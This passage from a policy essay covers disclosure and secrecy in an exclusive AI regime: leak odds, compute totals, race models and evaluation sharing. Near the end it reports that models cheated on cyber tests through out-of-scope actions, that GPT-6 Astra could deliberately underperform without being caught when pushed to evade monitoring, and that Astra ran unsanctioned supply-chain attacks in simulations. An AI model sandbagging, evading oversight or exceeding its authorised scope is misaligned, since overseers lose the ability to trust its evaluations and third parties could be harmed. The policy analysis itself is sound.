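The dates show that hiding the reasoning and the recipe gave OpenAI at best a short lead over a strong rival, but not that the announcement caused the rival model. Much of what DeepSeek needed was already public. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces o1 back to the trick of asking a model to "think step by step", introduced in a May 2022 paper. DeepSeek's training algorithm came from a paper its own researchers had published before o1 appeared. The company was probably working on reasoning already, since ten weeks is very little time to start from nothing. The announcement may have persuaded it to commit more chips, much as Hiroshima moved the Politburo, but outsiders cannot tell. The case also does not show that a group without DeepSeek's engineers or its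 earlier models could have done the same.

An exclusive regime can hardly avoid revealing that a dangerous capability exists. Once it says it is restricting a model because the model can break into banks, everyone knows that such a model exists. Repeating this to an excluded state adds almost no risk.

### Harmless items that add up

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had assembled it from public sources, but the government argued that the result was still secret. A judge issued a temporary injunction in March. The government dropped the case later that year, and the magazine printed the article. Wellerstein writes in *From classified to commonplace* that the secret eventually reached children's textbooks.

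The Smyth Report was an earlier example of how much readers can learn from a compilation. Even American physicists who had worked on the bomb learned from it much of what their colleagues in other specialities had done, although officials believed its contents were harmless.

An AI regime could make the same mistake while answering reasonable questions. Suppose it tells a foreign hospital network which product needs an urgent repair, tells an energy ministry what type of flaw is involved, and publishes the date on which a model found it. No single fact is enough for an attack, but someone who had all three would know which software to search, which versions to try and what to look for, and could have an ordinary AI model do the rest. Whoever clears an answer for release therefore has to know what the regime has already told everyone else, which is hard if each member handles its own correspondence.

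The argument is easy to abuse because an official can claim that any fact might be the missing piece. A reviewer inside the regime should at least have to name the other pieces and explain what they would add up to.

### The counterfactual test

To compare one disclosure with another, the members need to ask what difference each would make. Let *q*₀ be the chance that someone acquires the dangerous capability within a given period if the members say nothing, *q*₁ the chance if they disclose, and *L* the loss if it happens. Then

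expected harm of disclosure = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *L*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members know a method of breaking into bank payment systems, and that a criminal group using it would do £10 billion of damage. In March, nobody else knows the method. The chance that criminals acquire it within a year is 5% if the members keep quiet and 25% if they publish, so publishing has an expected cost of 20% of £10 billion, or £2 billion. By December, anyone can download a model that can find the method, and the chance is 60% even if the members keep quiet. Publishing the same text would then raise it to 61%, at an expected cost of £100 million, a twentieth of the cost in March.

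Anthropic ran an informal version of this test when it compared Fable 5 with weaker models after the June access order. Officials used the same reasoning in 1945, when they judged that everything in the Smyth Report was common knowledge among specialists, would come out soon anyway, or was not needed to build a bomb.

*q*₀ is the weak point because the members have to guess what other people know or could soon find out. After the war, many American politicians believed that other countries could build a bomb only with stolen secrets. Scientists told them that Soviet physicists would soon work out the rest on their own. The Soviet Union then built its bomb with the help of stolen secrets, so its success did not show which group was right.

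Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the chance that someone would get the knowledge anyway. They advise researchers to consider all the possible wrongdoers, many of whom have far less talent and computing power than a state agency with its own AI scientists. Researchers tend to think of the most capable adversary and conclude that publication changes nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe would also have each team ask what decision it would want the whole field to make, because researchers often say that another team will publish the same result soon, and if every team reasons that way, all of them publish. In an exclusive regime, each member could similarly excuse a leak to its own allies by predicting that another member would leak to them first.

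### Why telling every excluded state comes close to publishing

Members might hope to avoid the problem by informing excluded governments in confidence. How well this works depends heavily on how many they inform. If each recipient leaks with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then all *n* of them keep the secret with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

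If *p* is 2%, the chance of a leak is about 18% with 10 recipients and about 98% with 190, roughly the number of countries in the world. The chance also grows with time. If the 2% is a yearly risk, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of 10 governments leaks the secret within ten years.

Real leaks are not independent. If all the governments read the document on one shared system, and it can escape only through a break-in there, the chance of a leak stays at 2% however many governments have accounts. A mixture of shared and separate risks gives a chance somewhere in between. If half of each recipient's 2% comes from the shared system and half from its own staff, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% for 10 recipients and about 86% for 190. A shared system therefore helps a small group much more than a large one. It also gives spies a single, highly valuable target, which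 may push the 2% up.

Some recipients are also more likely to leak than others. If nine governments each have a 0.5% chance of leaking and a tenth has a 15% chance, the average is still about 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 19%. Without the tenth government, that chance drops to about 4%. Members can therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing whom to tell, but the governments they leave out will want to know why. Telling many governments may also make each one less careful, since investigators would struggle to trace a leak to one of 190 recipients.

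The formula leaves out recipients who want the capability for themselves. A government trying to build a flaw-finding model could do harm with the recipe without leaking it. The formula also doesn't measure how much a leak matters, which depends on the counterfactual test. An 18% chance of leaking model weights would be intolerable, but even a 98% chance of a leak is no reason to withhold a fact that criminals already know.

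### Sharing safety research with a rival

Sharing AI safety research often spreads capability too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute, reaches this conclusion when it examines whether a Cold War precedent applies to AI. The United States shared permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union. These are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and the American government feared accidental war, so it had good reason to want them on Soviet weapons too.

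Developers can use some safety research for other purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil whatever values the raters hold, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. A developer could also use a safety test, such as an evaluation of cyberattack skills, to train a model in the skills it tests. And discoveries about how models work internally, which researchers pursue mainly to make models safer, have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be particularly useful to Chinese developers, who have limited access to advanced chips.

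RAND also warns that even a pure safety device can increase danger, just as good brakes can encourage fast driving. American officials decided against giving Pakistan PALs partly because they feared that it would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. Making an AI system more dependable might similarly lead a military to use it where a failure could start a crisis.

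RAND therefore considers it safer to talk about nontechnical matters, such as frameworks for managing risk, "red lines" beyond which a capability calls for greater concern, and incident reporting. The United States might also learn from China, whose three existing AI regulations all required some form of incident reporting. Early contact would also build relationships. The Soviet Union had a history of such contact with American experts, but China and Pakistan did not, which impeded cooperation with them on PALs. RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up, so American secrets are worth protecting even if skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of them anyway.

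Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, are more open to sharing technical work. They agree that testing a model for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons skills can expose national security information, and add that a partner could hide a back door in jointly built infrastructure. But they find that the risk depends on the field, and that rivals may be able to cooperate on shared protocols and on ways to verify one another's claims about AI. PALs were also technical, and the United States could share them because the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about its nuclear weapons.

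RAND's advice is too cautious for most excluded states because it concerns China, a rival that already builds some of the world's most advanced AI, and treats China's commercial and military gains as harms. Bostrom distinguishes the risk of strengthening an enemy from the risk of strengthening a competitor. A regime that excludes others only because the technology is dangerous has given no reason to keep secrets that merely protect its lead. RAND's advice is also too generous about what conversations on risk frameworks can achieve, since a sceptical government cannot learn from them whether a particular model can break into its power grid.

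### Does secrecy mainly slow defenders?

Many computer security researchers would dispute that silence is the safe choice. People who find a software flaw usually warn the maker first and publish later. They argue that attackers will find the flaw anyway, that defenders can't repair what they don't know about, and that "security through obscurity" fails. AI researchers had a similar debate in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to write fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that withholding the original was futile.

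Nuclear history offers some support. Robert Oppenheimer told the general in charge of the wartime bomb project that progress required scientists to talk freely across specialities. After the war, scientists warned that sweeping secrecy would damage America's own weapons work. *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, a discussion of Wellerstein's book in The National Interest, concludes that secrecy has been of limited value against proliferation and has stifled public debate.

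Shevlane and Dafoe reply that openness works for software because programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Many other weaknesses can't be fixed this way. The design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing it in the 1960s would have helped attackers much more than defenders. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and society cannot easily stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

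Suppose, in the earlier example, that publication also lets banks make repairs that cut the damage of a break-in from £10 billion to £4 billion. Publishing in March would still be a mistake, because it would raise the expected loss from £0.5 billion (5% of £10 billion) to £1 billion (25% of £4 billion). Publishing in December would cut the expected loss from £6 billion to about £2.4 billion. Publishing reduces the expected loss when it cuts the damage by a larger factor than it raises the attackers' chances. The advocates of openness are therefore right about flaws that attackers could soon find and defenders can quickly repair, while the advocates of secrecy are right where discovery is hard, use is easy and no good defence exists.

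Both conditions can apply to the same AI system. The case for openness applies to a single flaw in a web browser, and as AI gets better at finding such flaws, they will stay secret for less time. The weights of the model that found the flaw should be kept secret, because whoever has them can look for another flaw after each repair. Flaws in old equipment are harder to classify. A grid operator that needs two years to replace its control systems gains little from a public warning that attackers can use within a week. It needs a private warning long before attackers learn of the flaw.

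## Is it safe to publish how much computing power the members use?

Members could answer some of an excluded state's questions by publishing the total number of operations their AI developers used in a year. Outsiders could see whether the members were speeding up or holding back. If the members had promised to stay below a yearly limit, outsiders could also compare the reported total with that limit, and might trust the total if someone could check it.

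A compute total is much less useful to an imitator than weights or a training recipe, because knowing that a model took 10^27 operations to train doesn't teach anyone how to train one. But a rival that sees the total may conclude that it is close enough to catch up, and an attacker may learn from a detailed breakdown which buildings matter most and when.

### From electric power to a training run

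Outsiders can already work out part of the total. Independent researchers use satellite images, building permits and company announcements to estimate the power capacity of the largest data centres. The example here converts power to compute for a site full of H100 chips that draws one gigawatt, a fifth of what Belfield expects a top training run to need by 2030. The figures that follow are round assumptions.

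An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and about twice that once it has its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A gigawatt therefore supports

1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 700,000 chips

Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that they achieve 40% of the maximum:

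700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10^20 operations per second

There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the largest run the site could finish in that time is

2.8 × 10^20 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^27 operations

That is about 120 times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

Someone who knows only the site's electrical power has to guess how much computing it does. Newer chips might do three times as many operations for the same electricity. The chips might achieve 30% of their maximum or 50%. The developer might give the whole site to one training run, or use three-quarters of it to serve customers. Together these possibilities give a range from about 4.5 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^27 operations, a factor of 20. An official total would disclose more than the site's existence, which anyone can see in a satellite photograph, because it would remove much of this uncertainty.

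A total is also less informative than it looks, because it combines training with answering users and can rise when a chatbot becomes popular. It cannot show whether the members kept to a limit on the size of each training run, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, because a hundred small runs can use as much computing power as one huge run. A state worried about that limit should ask for the size of the largest run, or whether any run exceeded the limit.

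### How much detail exposes a run

Suppose a member uses 10 units of computing power in the first quarter, 10 in the second, 25 in the third and 10 in the fourth, where one unit is 10^26 operations. Anyone who sees the quarterly figures will suspect a large training run of about 15 units between July and September, which the gigawatt site could have completed in 62 days. A rival now knows roughly how big the next model is and can guess when it will appear. If the quarterly figures had come out during the run, a spy would also have known when to try to steal the weights.

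The member could publish the same year in several ways:

| Form of publication | Published figures (units) | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quarterly totals | 10, 10, 25, 10 | A run of about 15 units in the third quarter |
| Quarterly totals rounded to the nearest 10 | 10, 10, 30, 10 | A run of about 20 units in the third quarter |
| Quarterly totals in wide bands | "under 30" four times | No visible run, and a yearly total anywhere below 120 |
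| One annual total | 55 | No single run above 55, and no timing |

Rounding hardly helps here, because the jump is larger than the rounding unit. Wide bands hide the run, but they may also hide what the excluded state wanted to know. If the member had promised to stay below 60 units a year, four reports of "under 30" would be compatible with using nearly twice that. An annual total of 55 is better for most purposes, because it hides the timing and still lets outsiders compare the claim with the promise. Bands work well when one of their edges is the promised limit, since outsiders then learn from "below 60" only that the member claims to have kept its promise.

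Annual figures stop protecting the member if it updates them too often. Suppose it publishes a total for the previous twelve months at the end of every quarter, and it used 10 units in each quarter of the year before. The published totals would be 40, 40 and then 55. Subtracting each total from the next reveals the extra 15 units as clearly as the quarterly figures did. Similarly, if three members publish a joint total and two of them also publish their own, anyone can calculate the third's.

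A breakdown of computing power by site is more dangerous than a breakdown by quarter. It would show a saboteur which sites use the most computing power, and a sudden peak at one site suggests that the developer is training the new model there and that the weights will be there too. An excluded state rarely needs this detail, because the national total is enough to judge whether the members are growing more powerful, and it doesn't reveal where the computing power is.

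### How knowing the gap can make a race more dangerous

Even if members publish only their total computing power, without addresses, a rival can see how far behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of what might follow, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

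The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can draw level only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning at that level is worth *s* − Δ to it, while losing to the leader is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore afford precautions up to the point where its rival no longer gains by cutting corners:

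*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.4, its safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. A leader can be more careful when it sees that its rival is far behind.

Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the teams might have had, and compare three conditions. The teams may know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everybody's. Putting a few values into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

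| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, because a team then can't tell whether it is weak enough to need to gamble. Once each team knows its own capability, weak teams start taking risks, but a reckless team wins only if its rival is also weak. When everybody's capability is public, a reckless team can win whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. As *µ* grows, the chance that both are weak shrinks faster than the chance that they are close, so publishing capabilities becomes more dangerous than letting each team know only its own.

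The exception is the first row, where enmity is low and cutting corners can make up for a lack of skill. Publication reduces the risk there, because a team that knows it is well ahead no longer has to guard against a rival it cannot see. The claim that "more information increases the danger" is therefore too strong if it refers to publishing what teams already know about themselves. It holds in every case only when the comparison is with teams that know nothing, even about themselves, and every member of an AI regime knows what chips it has.

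### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They keep the trade-off between safety and speed, and write *k* for a state's capability minus its safety. State 1 then wins against state 2 with probability

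*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and they call *m* decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, about 65% if *m* is 6, and more than 99% if *m* is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when small leads decide the race and enmity is high. In the example they plot, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes riskier once *m* passes 6. Below that, cutting corners adds so little to the chance of winning that even close rivals prefer to be careful, and the caution that comes from knowing there is a gap outweighs the other effects. Even when publishing is riskier, the added risk may be small. As *m* grows without limit, their model turns into the earlier one, whose formulas give about a 49% chance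 of disaster at those values of *µ* and enmity, whether information is public or private.

The value of *m* for AI is a matter of judgment. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works. If more compute reliably produces better models, *m* is high, and a compute total is an accurate measure of who is ahead but dangerous to publish. If clever methods matter more, the total is safer to publish but excluded states learn less from it.

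Two Cold War cases discussed by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest opposite answers. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build up its own force. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An honest published total would have removed the reason for the rush. The second case is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in full public view in October 1957. President Eisenhower began to treat the American satellite programme as urgent only after the launch, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

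The cases suggest that outsiders who lack a figure may imagine a worse one, but that showing a rival to be slightly ahead can start a race that was not happening. However, the cases were chosen to fit a theory, and many other things drove both contests. Sputnik was also a working machine, which is far more vivid than a line in an annual report.

Most excluded states are far behind the members. For them the models are reassuring, since a state that knows it is hopelessly behind has little to gain from recklessness, though this depends on how hostile it is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2021), a laggard that is only moderately adversarial, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as finding that a wide gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when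 hostility is high. They give North Korea as an example of a weak state that hostility drove to develop nuclear weapons anyway.

They also examine what happens if the eventual loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running dangerous tests during the race. The more the loser's conduct matters, the riskier the race becomes, whatever the states know about each other. This case fits AI more closely, because a laboratory that comes second still has a powerful model. Members therefore cannot judge whether publishing is safe by their own caution alone.

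None of these models quite describes an exclusive regime that publishes its own totals. Outsiders would know the size of the gap, but members would still have to guess how strong the outsiders were. A rival that learned it was close behind could speed up without the members realizing they should worry. Members could reduce this danger by asking the few states anywhere near their level to publish their totals too.

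The members could also make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model a promise by the winner to give away a share of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half to causes that everyone values as highly as their own success, enmity of 0.5 in effect falls to 0.25. A lead of 0.1 then supports safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The paper is about companies, but the same reasoning applies to states. A regime that credibly shares its benefits can publish more about its strength, because fewer outsiders will feel they have to beat it.

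### An experiment on falling behind

All this assumes that people respond to a rival's progress as the mathematics predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with paid volunteers in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

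Each player represented a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player was safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 points and the unsafe player earned 2.4. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

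The winner could still lose all earnings from the race in a "setback". The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

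The clearest other pattern was that players copied their rivals. When an opponent had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high, in the simpler versions of the analysis. There is much weaker evidence that players who fell behind, as in the paper's title, were more likely to play unsafe. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048), but the effect was not statistically significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe while their opponent was safe, the estimates were reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

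The experiment cannot show whether members should publish their totals, because every player could see the rival's progress and there was no comparison group who could not. Volunteers playing for a couple of pounds are also poor stand-ins for governments, and only the winner faced the danger in the game, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, if rivals respond more to each other's recklessness than to the distance between them, as the copying result suggests, members who publish a large compute total should also publish evidence of their precautions.

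### Revealing enough without revealing too much

A rival can use a detailed account of a country's computing sites to plan an attack as well as to compete in AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has wrecked most attempts to limit weapons of any kind. Two states could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, and each could prove it was not cheating by letting the other inspect it. They seldom agree, Coe and Vaynman argue, because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see other things that may help their government win a war.

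In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret weapons project succeeds in a given period, *G* what success would be worth to the cheat compared with being caught, and *k* the cost of trying. Let *τ* be the chance that the watcher detects a project that has not yet succeeded, and *S* the total value that the agreement creates for both sides. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the first condition for an agreement is

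[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most a cheat could expect to lose, because the rewards of the agreement stop once the project succeeds or the watcher detects it. Suppose *λ* is 10%, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. The temptation is then 5, and the watcher must have at least a 44% chance of detecting the project. If *G* rises to 80, the required chance rises to 67%. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side already has a hundred.

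The other condition protects the inspected state. The more that state reveals, the more the inspecting state learns that would be useful in a conflict. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if deterring cheating requires less openness than that. If monitoring revealed only whether the other side was cheating, there would always be some agreement both sides preferred to having none.

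How open the members are about compute depends largely on how much detail they publish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a national annual total gives outsiders a 10% chance of noticing a forbidden training run, quarterly totals for every site give them 50%, and inspectors inside the buildings give them 95%. If deterrence requires a 44% chance, the site totals are enough but the annual total is not. But if a rival could use the site totals to plan a few strikes that would cripple the members' whole programme, the members will refuse to publish them, and no level of detail will satisfy both sides.

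Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's example of a severe conflict between the two conditions. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Only intrusive inspections could provide it, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American spies before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards. By 1996 Iraq had suspended the programmes, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

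A state may keep inspectors out because openness would weaken it in a conflict. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that, without an agreement, a state in their model does this even when everyone already knows it is arming. Obstruction is therefore not always a sign of hidden weapons, although the United States interpreted Iraq's that way. An excluded state should be slow to conclude from a missing site list that the members are breaking their own limits. It can reasonably be more suspicious of a missing national total, since publishing the total would help an attacker very little.

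Some other technologies have been easier to limit by agreement. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count from outside, but failed to limit air and ground forces, which spies could not count that way. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and traced the difference to two properties: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors will see many unrelated secrets. Almost every attempt at an agreement has failed when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike, as with drones and cyber weapons.

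A gigawatt data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, so outsiders can check very roughly whether a national total for AI compute is plausible. But the use of the chips, like a cyber weapon, is invisible from outside, and the same chips can train a forbidden model, run a chatbot or analyse satellite pictures for an army. This favours publishing how much compute there is and being more careful about revealing what it is used for and where it is.

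### When the watchers are weaker than the watched

Coe and Vaynman wrote about watchers that could invade, impose sanctions or build weapons of their own. Many states excluded from an AI regime could do none of these things against the United States or its allies, which in one way makes openness easier. Being watched is dangerous because of what the watcher could do with the information, and a small country with no large AI programme and no long-range missiles could do very little with a compute total.

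But the excluded states' weakness also leaves the members little reason to agree to anything. In the model, a state accepts monitoring to avoid a harmful response from the other side. If the excluded states would put up with whatever the members did, the members would gain little from an agreement unless they wanted something else, such as other countries' help in enforcing chip controls, or their restraint in using and spreading open-weight models. Excluded states have more of this to offer when they bargain as a group than alone.

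The model also has only two players, whereas anyone can read a published figure. A total meant for Kenya or Uruguay also reaches China and any group planning sabotage. Members therefore have to choose the level of detail based on what the most capable hostile reader could do with it, even if the state that asked is harmless. This is a good reason not to publish site totals, but a poor reason to withhold a national annual total. A powerful rival probably has a fair estimate of the national total from satellites and spies, while weaker states are left guessing.

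### Warheads and plutonium

Governments have published comparable totals for nuclear weapons. In May 2010 the United States announced that its stockpile had held 5,113 warheads the previous September, and in 2024 it gave a figure of 3,748 for September 2023. Other countries could see from these totals that the stockpile had shrunk by more than a quarter, without learning any warhead designs or locations. Neither total included retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, of which there were thousands in 2010. A compute total would also need a careful definition of what it counts, since a member could lower it by leaving out military work or chips that its companies rent abroad.

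A compute total might show a rival that it is closer to catching up than it had thought. The 2010 warhead announcement could not, because every rival had already known for decades that the United States had thousands of warheads.

Declarations of civil plutonium are a better guide to the format. Under guidelines agreed in 1997, which the IAEA circulates as INFCIRC/549, nine countries, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, undertook to declare their civilian stocks of separated plutonium every year. They report the stock on 31 December to the nearest 100 kilograms. They divide it into broad categories, such as plutonium at reprocessing plants and plutonium in unused fuel, so nobody can find a particular store from the figures.

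Nobody can use the plutonium declarations to rule out a diversion either. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so rounding alone could conceal six bombs' worth. The declarations show whether a country's stock is growing, but inspectors, where there are any, have to detect theft or cheating. Annual compute totals would likewise show whether members' computing power is growing, but couldn't rule out that some of it had been diverted.

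Both series were also voluntary, and both have been interrupted. The first Trump administration stopped releasing the warhead total, and the Biden administration resumed it. China has not published a plutonium declaration for any year after 2016. An AI regime could withhold its computing figure in the year of its largest training run, when excluded states would most want it. If the regime had committed beforehand to a date and format, they would at least notice that the figure was missing.

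## Which evaluation findings can be shared?

A compute total shows how much the members are building, but only a test can show whether a model is dangerous. Members who run such a test must then decide how much about the test to reveal to other governments.

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the kind of result an exclusive regime might cite. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that each model started without login details, on a machine that could reach the network, and had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse. AISI did not deliberately include a way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route to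 the target when it reviewed the design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

### Seven levels of detail

AISI could have disclosed anything from the bare fact of the test to every command the models typed.

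| What the members disclose | What an excluded state learns | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That they tested a model's hacking skills | The members are checking for this danger | Almost nothing |
| That the model crossed a threshold | The members consider it dangerous | The name of a model worth stealing |
| The score | How reliable the skill is, and how it compares with older models | A rough idea of the odds |
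| The kind of task | Which of its own systems may be at risk | A hint about where to aim such a model |
| The tasks themselves | Whether the test was hard and fair | A practice ground for training another model |
| The elicitation method (how testers drew out the model's best performance) | Whether the testers tried hard enough | A way to get more out of similar models |
| The transcripts | What the model did at each step, including any cheating | Attacks to copy |

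Knowing the kind of task used in an evaluation is enough to describe a dangerous capability, but anyone with the tasks themselves, the method or the transcripts can start to reproduce it. In cybersecurity, most of the risk therefore begins when members release the tasks. A government rarely needs them to learn whether its hospitals are exposed.

A score can mislead if it is reported without the test conditions. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, disabled a Windows feature that protects passwords, and had no security staff watching the network. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services directly. An official who heard only "12 out of 12" might conclude that the model could break into any company, a conclusion the NCSC explicitly rejects. The conditions are safe to publish because attackers already know that an unwatched network is easier to break into.

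Members should also disclose whether the model cheated. AISI found in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Transcripts are the best evidence of cheating but also the most dangerous thing to release.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a completed task proves a model can do at least that much, although the skill may not carry over to other settings. A failed task proves much less, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts or stopped too early, or the model may have held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. Members can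 therefore use a test to show that a model is dangerous, but a low score is poor evidence that one of their own models is safe.

An outsider may be unable to reconcile two honestly reported scores without knowing what kind of task each one measured. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Later that month, AISI reported nearly the opposite. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI simulated everyday coding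 while AISI ran a security test with the model's cyber filters off. A government that knew this could conclude that Astra might behave well in everyday coding but badly in a hacking exercise.

Publishing the tasks can also make them less reliable as tests, because the next model may learn the answers in training. OpenAI built new tests for Astra partly because earlier exposure to known software flaws can distort a model's score. Zero Energy took five months to build, so members would not want to replace it after every enquiry.

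### Thurnherr's two questions

Governments have needed a rule for these decisions since they began setting up AI testing institutes. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes one for the British and American institutes, which belong to an international network of such bodies. She starts with information that would be useful to share, because it would build trust, help partners do their own work, or bring governments closer to agreement. She then asks two questions:

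- Does it include sensitive or proprietary information?
- If it leaked, could it advance capability research or increase national security risks?

If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

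Thurnherr calls the safest tier "No Brainers". It includes standards for which models to evaluate and how, standards for managing risk, definitions of an AI incident, evaluation software, and lessons about running an institute.

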